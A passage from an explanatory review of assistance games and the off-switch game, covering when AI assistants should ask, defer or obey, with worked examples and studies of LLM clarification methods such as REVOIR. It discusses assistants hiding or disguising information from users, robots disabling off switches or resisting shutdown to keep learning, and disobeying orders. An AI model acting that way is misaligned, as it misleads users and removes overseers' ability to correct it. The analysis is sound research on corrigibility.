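The problem is even harder when the person and the assistant each see things the other can't. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that solving such games is NEXP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve all of them efficiently. If the person and the assistant share everything they know, the game becomes a POMDP, which is probably easier but still hard in the worst case.

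Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant that could handle a huge number of possible houses because it looked for a good plan rather than a perfect one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, provides the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The paper measures success by comparing the total reward with what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

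Separate phases also have practical advantages. Developers can test a learned reward function before any system acts on it, and they can reuse it to train many systems. They can collect people's judgements in a few sessions, whereas no one could be available to answer questions throughout the training of a large AI model. An assistant trained this way can still ask its users questions later, but only if it has learned when to ask during training.

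### Changing what the person sees

An assistant that learns while it acts can find out what people want in ways other than asking them. It can also control what people see, and Emmons and colleagues study when it would have a reason to.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception. In RLHF, a model may get a better rating by hiding its mistakes from the raters. The assistant in an assistance game shares the person's true reward, so making a good impression does not in itself increase its reward.

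In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a remote machine. The installation fails half the time, and by default the machine doesn't record whether it worked. The user can then run an experiment, which has a reward of 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a record, the expected reward of running the experiment is −0.5, so the user shouldn't run it. If the assistant switches on the record first, the user can check it and run the experiment only if the installation worked, which raises the expected reward to 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches on the record, even though this reveals its own failures.

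But Emmons and colleagues also prove that the best assistant must sometimes take an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same immediate reward and the same effect on the world. They call this *observation interference*.

In one of their examples, a user has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about which company made the CPU. Both computers are CPU machines. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, but doesn't know which she prefers.

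If the user picks whichever computer is better for the current job, her choice reveals only which CPU maker she prefers. If the assistant makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals the preference that it needs to know. Suppose the right CPU maker is worth 0.1, the right type of machine is worth 1, and the assistant starts from even odds:

| What the assistant does | Reward from her choice | Reward from its later choice | Total |
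|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real options | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Disguises one computer | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Shows the real options and asks which type she prefers | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 − cost of asking |

Disguising a computer is better than staying silent, but asking is better still if the penalty for asking is below 0.05. This limit is the same no matter how many later jobs depend on the answer. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that face many decisions, where asking about each one would be a burden.

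The user could also reveal her preference by following a code, such as picking the first computer if she likes GPU machines and the second if she likes CPU machines. The assistant would then have no reason to disguise anything. But she would have to agree on the code with the assistant beforehand and ignore which computer suits her current job, so Emmons and colleagues think this is implausible.

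Direct communication is a simpler solution. They prove that if the person and the assistant can exchange unlimited messages that take no time or effort, at least one best pair of policies involves no interference. This holds even if the person takes everything at face value and considers only immediate outcomes. Real messages take time and can be misunderstood, so some of the incentive to interfere may remain.

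Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because people who know the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. For example, an assistant might hide every version of a program that won't run on the user's computer. A user who knows this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Similarly, a user who knows that the assistant sometimes disguises computers can allow for the chance that a "GPU machine" isn't one. But if she doesn't know, the assistant has misled her in the ordinary sense, though for her benefit.

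### When less detail leads to better choices

The assistant has a different reason to show less when the user makes Boltzmann errors. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which identifies the better setting and gives the difference in value, or a summary, which only identifies the better setting.

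A user who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average. At β = 1, they choose it 98% of the time. With the manual, they choose it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The summary gives a slightly higher average reward, but this depends on β:

| β | Average reward with the summary | Average reward with the manual |
|---|---|---|
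| 0.2 | 2.76 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some task in which showing less is better. At β = 0.2, for instance, the summary would be better if the rewards were 5 and 35. With rewards of 1 and 7, an assistant that assumes β = 3 when β is really 0.2 shows the summary, and the user loses 0.32. An assistant that assumes β = 0.2 when β is really 3 shows the manual, and the user loses only 0.02, so it is again safer to guess β too low.

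The result also depends on the model of human error. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread the manual because it is more complicated, but the calculation doesn't include its length or difficulty. The summary helps only because it makes an unimportant choice look more important, and the Boltzmann model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more seems to be at stake. If the user chose wrongly 10% of the time whatever the stakes, both documents would give an average reward of 3.6.

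These examples show that an assistant can share a person's goals exactly and still have a reason to hide things from that person, so developers who want an honest assistant can't rely on shared goals alone. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are withholding information and let users override this. That would work well for the summary, which contains nothing false and could link to the manual, but less well for the disguised computer, because telling the user about the disguise would defeat its purpose.

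Hiding information can also take a decision away from the person. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice between five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The person saw the first number for every product, the assistant saw the second number for two of them, and the assistant could hide products before the person chose. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the best policy was to hide four of the five products. The assistant then effectively made the choice, although it knew less about the products than the person did. With a more rational person, hiding that many products wasted information that only the person had.

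## When should an assistant leave the decision to a fallible person?

An assistant can leave the whole decision to the person, even when it has its own view, instead of hiding options from them. Whether it should depends on how sure it is of what the person wants and how good the person's judgment is. The standard model of this choice is the off-switch game, which is where the example of the toddler in the self-driving car comes from.

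### Act, switch off or wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has turned it off. They wanted to know whether making the robot uncertain about its goal would remove that reason.

The robot has one plan in mind. The plan is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can:

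- act, which earns U whatever the person thinks
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- propose the plan and wait, which earns U if the person allows it and 0 if the person switches the robot off

The game fits any yes-or-no decision that an assistant could hand over. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and let E[...] mean the average over the robot's belief. The gain from deferring is then

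E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person never errs, they allow the plan when U is at least 0 and stop it otherwise, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0. On average, this is at least as good as acting, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0. If the plan could turn out either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than both, because it blocks the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. This is the theorem that getting an answer before deciding can't hurt on average if asking has no downside, applied to a single yes-or-no question.

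The result holds however confident the robot is, as long as it has some doubt. If it has none, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the person will decide wrongly makes waiting a loss. The robot also has to believe that the person's decision depends on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never be better than both of the other options.

### When the person makes mistakes

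Now let the person make Boltzmann errors:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × U))

This approval curve rises from near 0 for terrible plans to near 1 for excellent ones, and it is steeper when β is higher. To get a formula for the gain, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². A standard property of normal distributions is that

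E[(U − μ) × π(U)] = σ² × E[slope of π at U]

Rearranging this gives the reward from deferring:

E[π(U) × U] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[slope of π at U]

If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which earns μ. Subtracting μ leaves the slope term minus μ times the chance that the person stops the plan. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which earns 0, and what remains is the slope term minus |μ| times the chance that the person allows the plan. In both cases the person has overruled what the robot would have done by itself, which the paper calls a correction:

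gain from deferring = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The last term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to the plan's value. It grows when the robot has a clear favourite and the person often overrules it. The slope term is the benefit of the person's approval depending on U. It is larger when the robot is more uncertain, because the person has more to correct.

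For a Boltzmann chooser, the slope at U is β × π(U) × (1 − π(U)). The slope is small when β is low or when the person gives nearly the same answer to every plan the robot might propose. For example, if someone almost always presses the off switch, the robot learns little when they press it again.

### One plan and five judges

Suppose our assistant has found a non-refundable holiday package that is worth +3 to the traveller with probability 0.7 and −4 otherwise, so buying it is worth 0.9 on average. The assistant can instead show the traveller the package and let them decide.

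| The traveller's β | Allows a good plan | Allows a bad plan | Gain from deferring | Plan's expected value after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 95% | 2% | 1.08 | −3.29 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 31% | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 40% | −0.18 | +0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.45 | +0.90 |

Deferring stops being worthwhile at a β of about 0.17. The formula with σ² doesn't apply exactly, because a belief with two possible values isn't a bell curve, but it still explains roughly where the switch comes. When β is low, the approval curve is nearly a straight line with slope β/4. For any belief with a positive mean, deferring then beats acting if

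β > 2μ / (μ² + σ²)

Here μ is 0.9 and σ² is 10.29, so the estimate is 0.16. An assistant with the same average but less uncertainty would require better judgment from the person before deferring.

The last column of the table compares deferring with asking the traveller and weighing the answer as evidence. Acting and deferring differ only when the traveller says no. Acting then earns whatever the plan is worth and deferring earns 0, so deferring is better exactly when the plan's expected value after a "no" is negative. An assistant that weighs the answer would drop the plan in the same cases. If β is above 0.17, the two assistants do the same thing. Below that, the plan's expected value is still positive after a "no", so the assistant that weighs the answer buys the plan anyway and gains nothing by asking, while the one that defers gives up a plan that was good on average.

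This applies to a single answer. At β = 0.1, two independent refusals would bring the plan's expected value just below 0, so asking twice would be worth 0.05 if asking had no downside. But the two refusals may not be independent, because someone who has misread the brochure once will probably misread it again.

Here it is safer to guess β too high, whereas in earlier examples it was safer to guess too low. If the assistant assumes β = 0.1 when it is really 1, it won't defer, and the traveller loses 1.08. If it assumes 1 when the truth is 0.1, it defers, and the traveller loses only 0.18. The safer direction changes because the two kinds of example involve different β's. Assuming a low β for past behaviour keeps the assistant unsure of what the traveller wants, which favours deferring, while assuming a low β for the traveller's answer makes the assistant dismiss a refusal.

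Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has many possible plans, because a robot that is unsure about everything can't tell which plan to propose.

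### Other kinds of mistake

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Wängberg and colleagues, models a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has the reverse of their true reward function, instead of using the bell curve or the Boltzmann formula. The person has only two options, so any mistake amounts to choosing as if they wanted the opposite.

The robot's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's chances of judging a good plan and a bad plan correctly. (The paper misprints some of these terms in its results, though the proof of its main theorem has the right ones.) When the plan looks good on average, deferring is better than acting if

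P(bad) × average loss × P(stops a bad plan) > P(good) × average gain × P(stops a good plan)

For the holiday package, deferring is better than acting when 1.2 × P(stops a bad plan) > 2.1 × P(stops a good plan). Deferring to a traveller who approves everything without reading it does no harm, since the assistant would have bought the package anyway. Deferring to one who refuses everything loses 0.9 compared with buying it. A nervous traveller who stops every bad plan can also stop up to 57% of the good ones before deferring becomes worse than acting.

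The five numbers are enough only if the error rate doesn't depend on the stakes among good plans or among bad plans, although Wängberg and colleagues present the formula as a complete account for any pattern of errors. Suppose bad plans are equally likely to be worth −1 or −9, and the person has β = 1. The person lets through 27% of the plans worth −1 and almost none of those worth −9, so the average loss per bad plan is 0.13. Multiplying the average error rate by the average loss gives 0.67, about five times the correct figure.

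The same difference matters for a well-known criticism of the game. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Stuart Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once earns 40 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge earns 40.5. If Alice's reply is misleading with probability ε, however much is at stake, deferring earns

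40.5 − 41 × ε

Leaving the decision to Alice is worse than booking at once when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth points out that Rob would still be willing to listen to her, because a free answer can't hurt, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

The 1.2% limit assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. If she makes Boltzmann errors instead, most of her mistakes concern hotels worth close to 0, where they do little damage. She could then answer wrongly about 8% of the time before Rob would do better without her. Slips and misheard replies do happen at a fixed rate, though, so the stricter limit applies to a confident assistant with a poor microphone.

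Deferring also takes the person's time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the original game hold only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. If the assistant were 99% sure of the holiday package, deferring to a perfect judge would raise its expected payoff by only 0.04. If asking reduced the payoff by more than that, the assistant would go ahead alone.

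### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues relax this assumption and find that an assistant may do best by acting without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes the code, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

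| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. She expects an average of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and an average of +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Both choices are wrong for legacy code, where she blocks an action worth +3 and allows one worth −1. The average over all four cases is 1.

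Without further communication, the best policy is to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. This policy earns 1.75 on average. If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, she could make the right decision in every case, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it defers every time. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows.

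Partial improvements in information or communication can instead make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number gets the best result, 1, when the assistant always asks. If she can see the whole number, the best result rises to 1.33, but achieving it requires the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues show that giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the user a few more messages, can also make it defer less often. More information for either side, or more messages between them, never lowers the reward as long as both play their best policies. Garber and colleagues warn, however, that the reward in such a model may omit some of what the person cares about, so a policy that maximises it by avoiding oversight could still be bad.

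A request for permission helps only if the person understands why the assistant is making it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that wants to snatch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, so the grasp has an expected reward of −840. The operator on the floor can't see this. She knows only that such grasps are hazardous 30% of the time and are otherwise worth 430, which gives

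0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

She would therefore approve the plan if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change anything, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls into the aisle.

If the robot and the operator had agreed that the robot would ask only after detecting a hazard, its request would warn her and she would stop the grasp. Tong calculates that this agreement gains 96 on average, even though the robot assigns only a 50% probability to the operator having these priorities. In this example and the file deletion one, an assistant that asks about everything makes its requests less informative. The assistant can avoid this problem by plainly stating what it has seen, if the person can understand the statement.

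### Should robots obey orders?

Refusing permission is the simplest kind of instruction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders, each for one of several actions. The robot sees each order but can choose a different action. It knows each action's features but not how much the person values each feature, and it learns these weights from the orders.

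The paper compares this robot with one that always obeys. The best possible robot averages the weights over its current belief and takes the action that scores highest under that average. It never does worse on average than the obedient robot, because it could always choose to obey. The paper's main theorem is that this best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational.

If the person never errs, the robot can rule out any weights under which one of the orders was not the best action. The latest order is best under all the weights that remain, so it is also best on average. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that has seen enough orders learns the true weights and can recognise a mistaken order, an advantage it gives up if it must obey.

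The simulations used 10 actions, 10 features, random weights and a fairly noisy person (β = 0.5, which the paper writes as 2). As the robot learned, it gained a growing reward advantage over the obedient robot and obeyed less often. In the end it followed an order only when it was the best action. With a more erratic person, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying but took longer to learn when to do so.

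All this assumes that the robot has the right model. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it considers the wrong features. A robot that also considered features the person doesn't care about was more obedient than it should have been, but still ended up with the greatest possible advantage. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply obeyed.

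A train example shows why missing features have this effect. Suppose a traveller can choose a train that takes 2 hours and costs €20, one that takes 3 hours and costs €30, or one that takes 4 hours and costs €40. The traveller orders the middle one because it is the only train with step-free access. An assistant that knows only about time and price scores the middle train exactly halfway between the other two, whatever weights it uses. The middle train can never score higher than both of the others, so the assistant concludes that the traveller has made a mistake and books another.

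The way the robot learns also affects how obedient it is. One common method ignores prior beliefs and picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this method follows the person's first order whenever any robot of this general kind would. A wrong β doesn't change its actions, because it only scales all the weights equally. The theoretically best robot has neither guarantee, because its prior beliefs can outweigh an order, and β affects how easily they do.

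### Confidence in a wrong model

A fallible person's veto becomes less valuable as the assistant grows more confident. For the holiday package and a traveller with β = 1, deferring stops being worthwhile once the assistant is about 96.5% sure that the plan is good. If it is 98% sure, it expects the traveller to be 0.06 better off if it doesn't ask. But if the correct probability is still 0.7, not asking leaves the traveller 1.08 worse off on average.

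Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the game. Making the assistant uncertain was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, since the assistant would defer whenever it might be wrong. But if people can send misleading signals, whether it defers depends on its prior beliefs, and the right prior may be just as hard to specify. Overruling Alice about a hotel looks sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable, but overruling her looks much worse if Rob is about to carry out a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange, another of Russell's examples.

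*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a case in which no instruction from the person could help. A robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but the faulty formula makes the risky action best for both values. In 5% of cases, the formula is faulty and θ is 1, so the robot takes the risky action and loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average payoff. The others earn at most 2, so the average is negative and the person would be better off without the robot.

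Adding an off switch doesn't help. An instruction to stop can affect the robot's decision only by changing its belief about θ, and under its model stopping isn't the best action for any θ, so no amount of evidence would make Carey's robot stop. In the block-building task, nothing the person could do changed the literal robot's behaviour either, but its model was correct and stronger evidence would have worked.

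If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can do well again. They order the safe action and then order the robot to stop if it does something else, which earns 0.9 on average. But the robot may then avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive:

- The robot gets a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working properly, so it earns nothing for the person.
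- The robot gets the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch is slightly costly, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an impossibility result for agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutting down earns 0 forever, while the agent's reward function gives positive rewards to some outcomes that people consider catastrophic. An agent that compares only these rewards has no reason to choose shutdown over such an outcome.

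### Fully updated deference

Carey's robot ignores the person because of a programming error. Another argument is that an assistant may resist the off switch simply because it expects to learn more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, starts with an AI that considers three reward functions possible. When the AI sees its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the function it has been pursuing is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

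Suppose the AI's best compromise between the two remaining reward functions would earn 50 under either of them. If the programmers take over, they will pursue the right reward function less skilfully than the AI could, but still earn 60. The AI should then let them switch it off, even though it is much more capable, because their knowledge of the goal is worth more in this case than its extra skill.

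But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which reward function is right, and then pursue that one. If this would earn 100, it is better than shutting down. The AI can work this out in advance, so its current uncertainty gives it no reason to allow the shutdown. Designers can't solve this by making the AI believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing, because the AI would then have no reason to think that the programmers know the goal better than it does.

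Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game in which the person's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

If one of the three reward functions is the true one, this outcome isn't obviously bad, because the AI learns what people want and then provides it better than they could. The danger comes when none of them is right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know which colour they prefer, so it will ask them, but it has no further use for them once it knows the answer.

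Arbital accepts that a prior which reliably led to people's true values would largely solve the problem, but doubts that anyone knows how to write one. So the disagreement is mainly about how likely the AI's model is to contain the truth. The Astral Codex Ten post reports an exchange on this between Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that a method for learning human values is a real advance over writing them down, just as an algorithm for square roots is an advance over guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method would probably be much simpler than a full description of human values, but replied that if it learns the wrong thing, learning from people does nothing to make the AI accept shutdown.

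Both points seem right, and they concern different questions. Uncertainty gives an assistant a good reason to accept correction about anything its model represents as uncertain, but it doesn't protect against errors outside the model, where an off switch is most needed.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

One reply is that an assistant can test its model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it checked whether it would have obeyed after seeing only that order. A robot that learns by their simpler method should nearly always pass this check, so frequent failures suggest that it is missing a feature, and it then keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. The check would also flag the traveller who keeps ordering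 the middle train.

Carey shows how the test can miss an error. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. If the person always orders the good action, the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action each time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. The test compares the person's orders with the robot's description of them, so it can't detect a fault in the description.

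*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, proves that under certain conditions, an assistant of this kind will shut down when it should. Among other things, the assistant must know everything the person has observed and actually be able to shut itself down, and the person must never ask for a shutdown when carrying on would be better. The file deletion example violates the condition about observations, and a fallible person violates the one about mistaken requests.

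Carey therefore recommends a stop mechanism that depends on as little as possible. It would be a small piece of code that engineers can verify and that can override the rest of the system even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all contain errors. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep this code in place. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

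Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores the more unusual idea of giving an AI the main goal of being turned off. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do useful work as the best way to get turned off, while one strong enough to escape control would switch itself off. This doesn't depend on uncertainty about human preferences. But designers would have to stop the AI from taking a destructive route to shutdown, or from first creating other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

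### Erring towards obedience

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. They suggest giving robots too many features instead of too few, and using the learning method that obeys early orders.

The holiday package shows when this advice is cheap to follow. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that the plan is good. It may be right to be so confident, or its model may be wrong and the correct figure may be 70%. If it defers anyway, the traveller gains or loses:

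| | Correct probability is 98% | Correct probability is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller with β = 1 | −0.06 | +1.08 |
| Traveller with β = 0.1 | −1.20 | −0.18 |

Deferring to the careful traveller is worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that the assistant's model is wrong in this way. Deferring to the careless traveller is a mistake whether the model is right or wrong, and a large one if it is right. A rule of obedience therefore suits adults who understand the plan, but the car should still not obey the toddler.

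## Do people and AI assistants ask when they should?

Few people work out the value of an answer before asking a question, but their behaviour may still roughly match the ask-or-act rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by having people respond to a question in one experiment and to an instruction in another.

### Cocktails, cabinets and sledgehammers

In the first experiment, 125 people read scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. They could respond by listing every drink, naming only the cocktails, naming only the soft drinks, or asking what the customer wanted. The customer was either equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, or almost certain to want a particular one of the two. The bar had either four drinks or eight, which changed the effort of listing them all.

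With eight drinks, people asked more often when they didn't know what the customer wanted. With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, here the average loss from replying without knowing the customer's taste. Naming the right kind of drink is worth 1, naming the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 minus the effort. The chance of asking is then

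P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

Here c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ sets how sharply asking increases with regret. The average fitted values were c = 0.18 and τ = 3.6. Together with the fitted values for effort and uncertainty, they give roughly these predictions:

| Drinks | Customer's taste | Best immediate reply | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
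|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Unknown | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight | Almost certain | Name one kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four | Unknown | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four | Almost certain | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

With four drinks, listing them all is the best immediate reply whether or not the bartender knows the customer's taste, so the regret doesn't change. This model fitted the data better than versions that left out effort or uncertainty. But because its curve is gentle, it predicts that people would ask about a third of the time even when they had nothing to gain.

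In the second experiment, 120 people imagined that someone had told them to do something, such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take each of several actions. The kitchen in that example had one, two or three closed cabinets. In some scenes a mistake was minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

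Ratings for asking rose by 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, but didn't rise any further when there were three. Ratings for acting at once fell by 26 points with two possibilities and by another 8 with three. Part of this fall may come from the rating scale, because someone determined to open a cabinet without asking has to divide their rating among two or three cabinets. Expensive mistakes raised the ratings for asking by only 4 or 5 points.

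These results fit the ask-or-act rule less well than those of the first experiment. If the cabinets are equally likely, a guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two thirds of the time with three, so an answer is worth a third more with three. An answer's value should also grow in proportion to how bad a mistake would be, so doubt should matter far more to someone holding a sledgehammer. But going from one possibility to two raised the ratings for asking by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were minor.

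People may simply ask whenever they are in doubt, or they may be following the rule. The questions in these scenes would have taken only a few seconds. That may be less trouble than even a minor mistake, in which case the rule would also recommend asking in every uncertain scene. Varying how much trouble it is to ask could separate these explanations, but Tsvilodub and colleagues leave that for future work.

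### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, applies the rule explicitly. Suppose a user wants to know who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, without saying whether they mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. REVOIR estimates the two sides of the rule in three steps:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the ratings to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
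2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each possible intent. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five possible questions and simulates the user's replies to each. After every reply, it updates the probabilities and rates a new answer. The weighted average, minus any cost of the messages, is the value of asking.

If REVOIR gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.6 and the remake 0.4, naming the 1947 actor is worth 0.6. Asking which film the user means would lead to the right answer either way, so it is worth 1 minus any penalty for asking. In these tests, a message is penalized only if it exceeds a word limit. The penalty therefore depends on how much the user has to read and write, not on the interruption itself.

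The first test used a set of 2,000 questions with several possible meanings each. A language model played a user who had one meaning in mind, and another model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model:

| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
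| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Maximise information gain, highest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Ask until certain enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Reason step by step, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Answer at once, knowing the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The last row shows roughly the best score the model could reach in its own words. REVOIR's first two questions closed about a third of the gap between answering at once and that score. The version that maximised information gain needed about five questions to do equally well and did no better with nine, as one would expect if many of its questions reduced uncertainty without improving the answer.

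The differences in score are small, though, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning did about as well as REVOIR's lowest-compute setting with twice as many questions. Running the ordinary method 20 times and picking the best result scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but used more than three times as much computation as REVOIR's highest-compute setting. REVOIR's answers scored higher than every version of ordinary reasoning with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini.

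In the second test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated household for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

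Better timing can't explain all of this lead. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that asked at every opportunity, although that assistant had many more answers. REVOIR must therefore have made better use of the answers or of the example profiles. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50% of preferences, about the same as the assistant that always asked, but it needed one eleventh as many questions.

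### When the user can object

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the first test with a simulated user who could reject an answer and explain what they had meant. REVOIR then asked fewer questions at every word limit. At the highest limit, the average number of questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6, and questions and corrections together averaged 3.9. At the lowest limit, that combined total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The ordinary method asked more questions, 4.5 instead of 3.8, even though mistakes were now easier to correct.

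More reasoning didn't make ordinary models better at deciding when to ask. The researchers varied how much GPT-5.4-mini could reason before it replied. At settings above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer instead of checking whether they have understood the request. All three are small, cheap models, so the strongest models may behave differently.

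When allowed more than minimal reasoning, Gemini also tended to cover several meanings at once instead of asking, for instance by listing the actors from four versions of the film. These direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, because the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every meaning works well only when there are few of them or the user is patient.

Language models played the users in all of these tests. Nine people later read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulated ones.

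### Unsure, but not asking

REVOIR makes a model state its probabilities and then use them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examined what models do without that procedure. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees the target pattern, while an AI partner sees 24 similar-looking pieces and has to place the right ones. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces.

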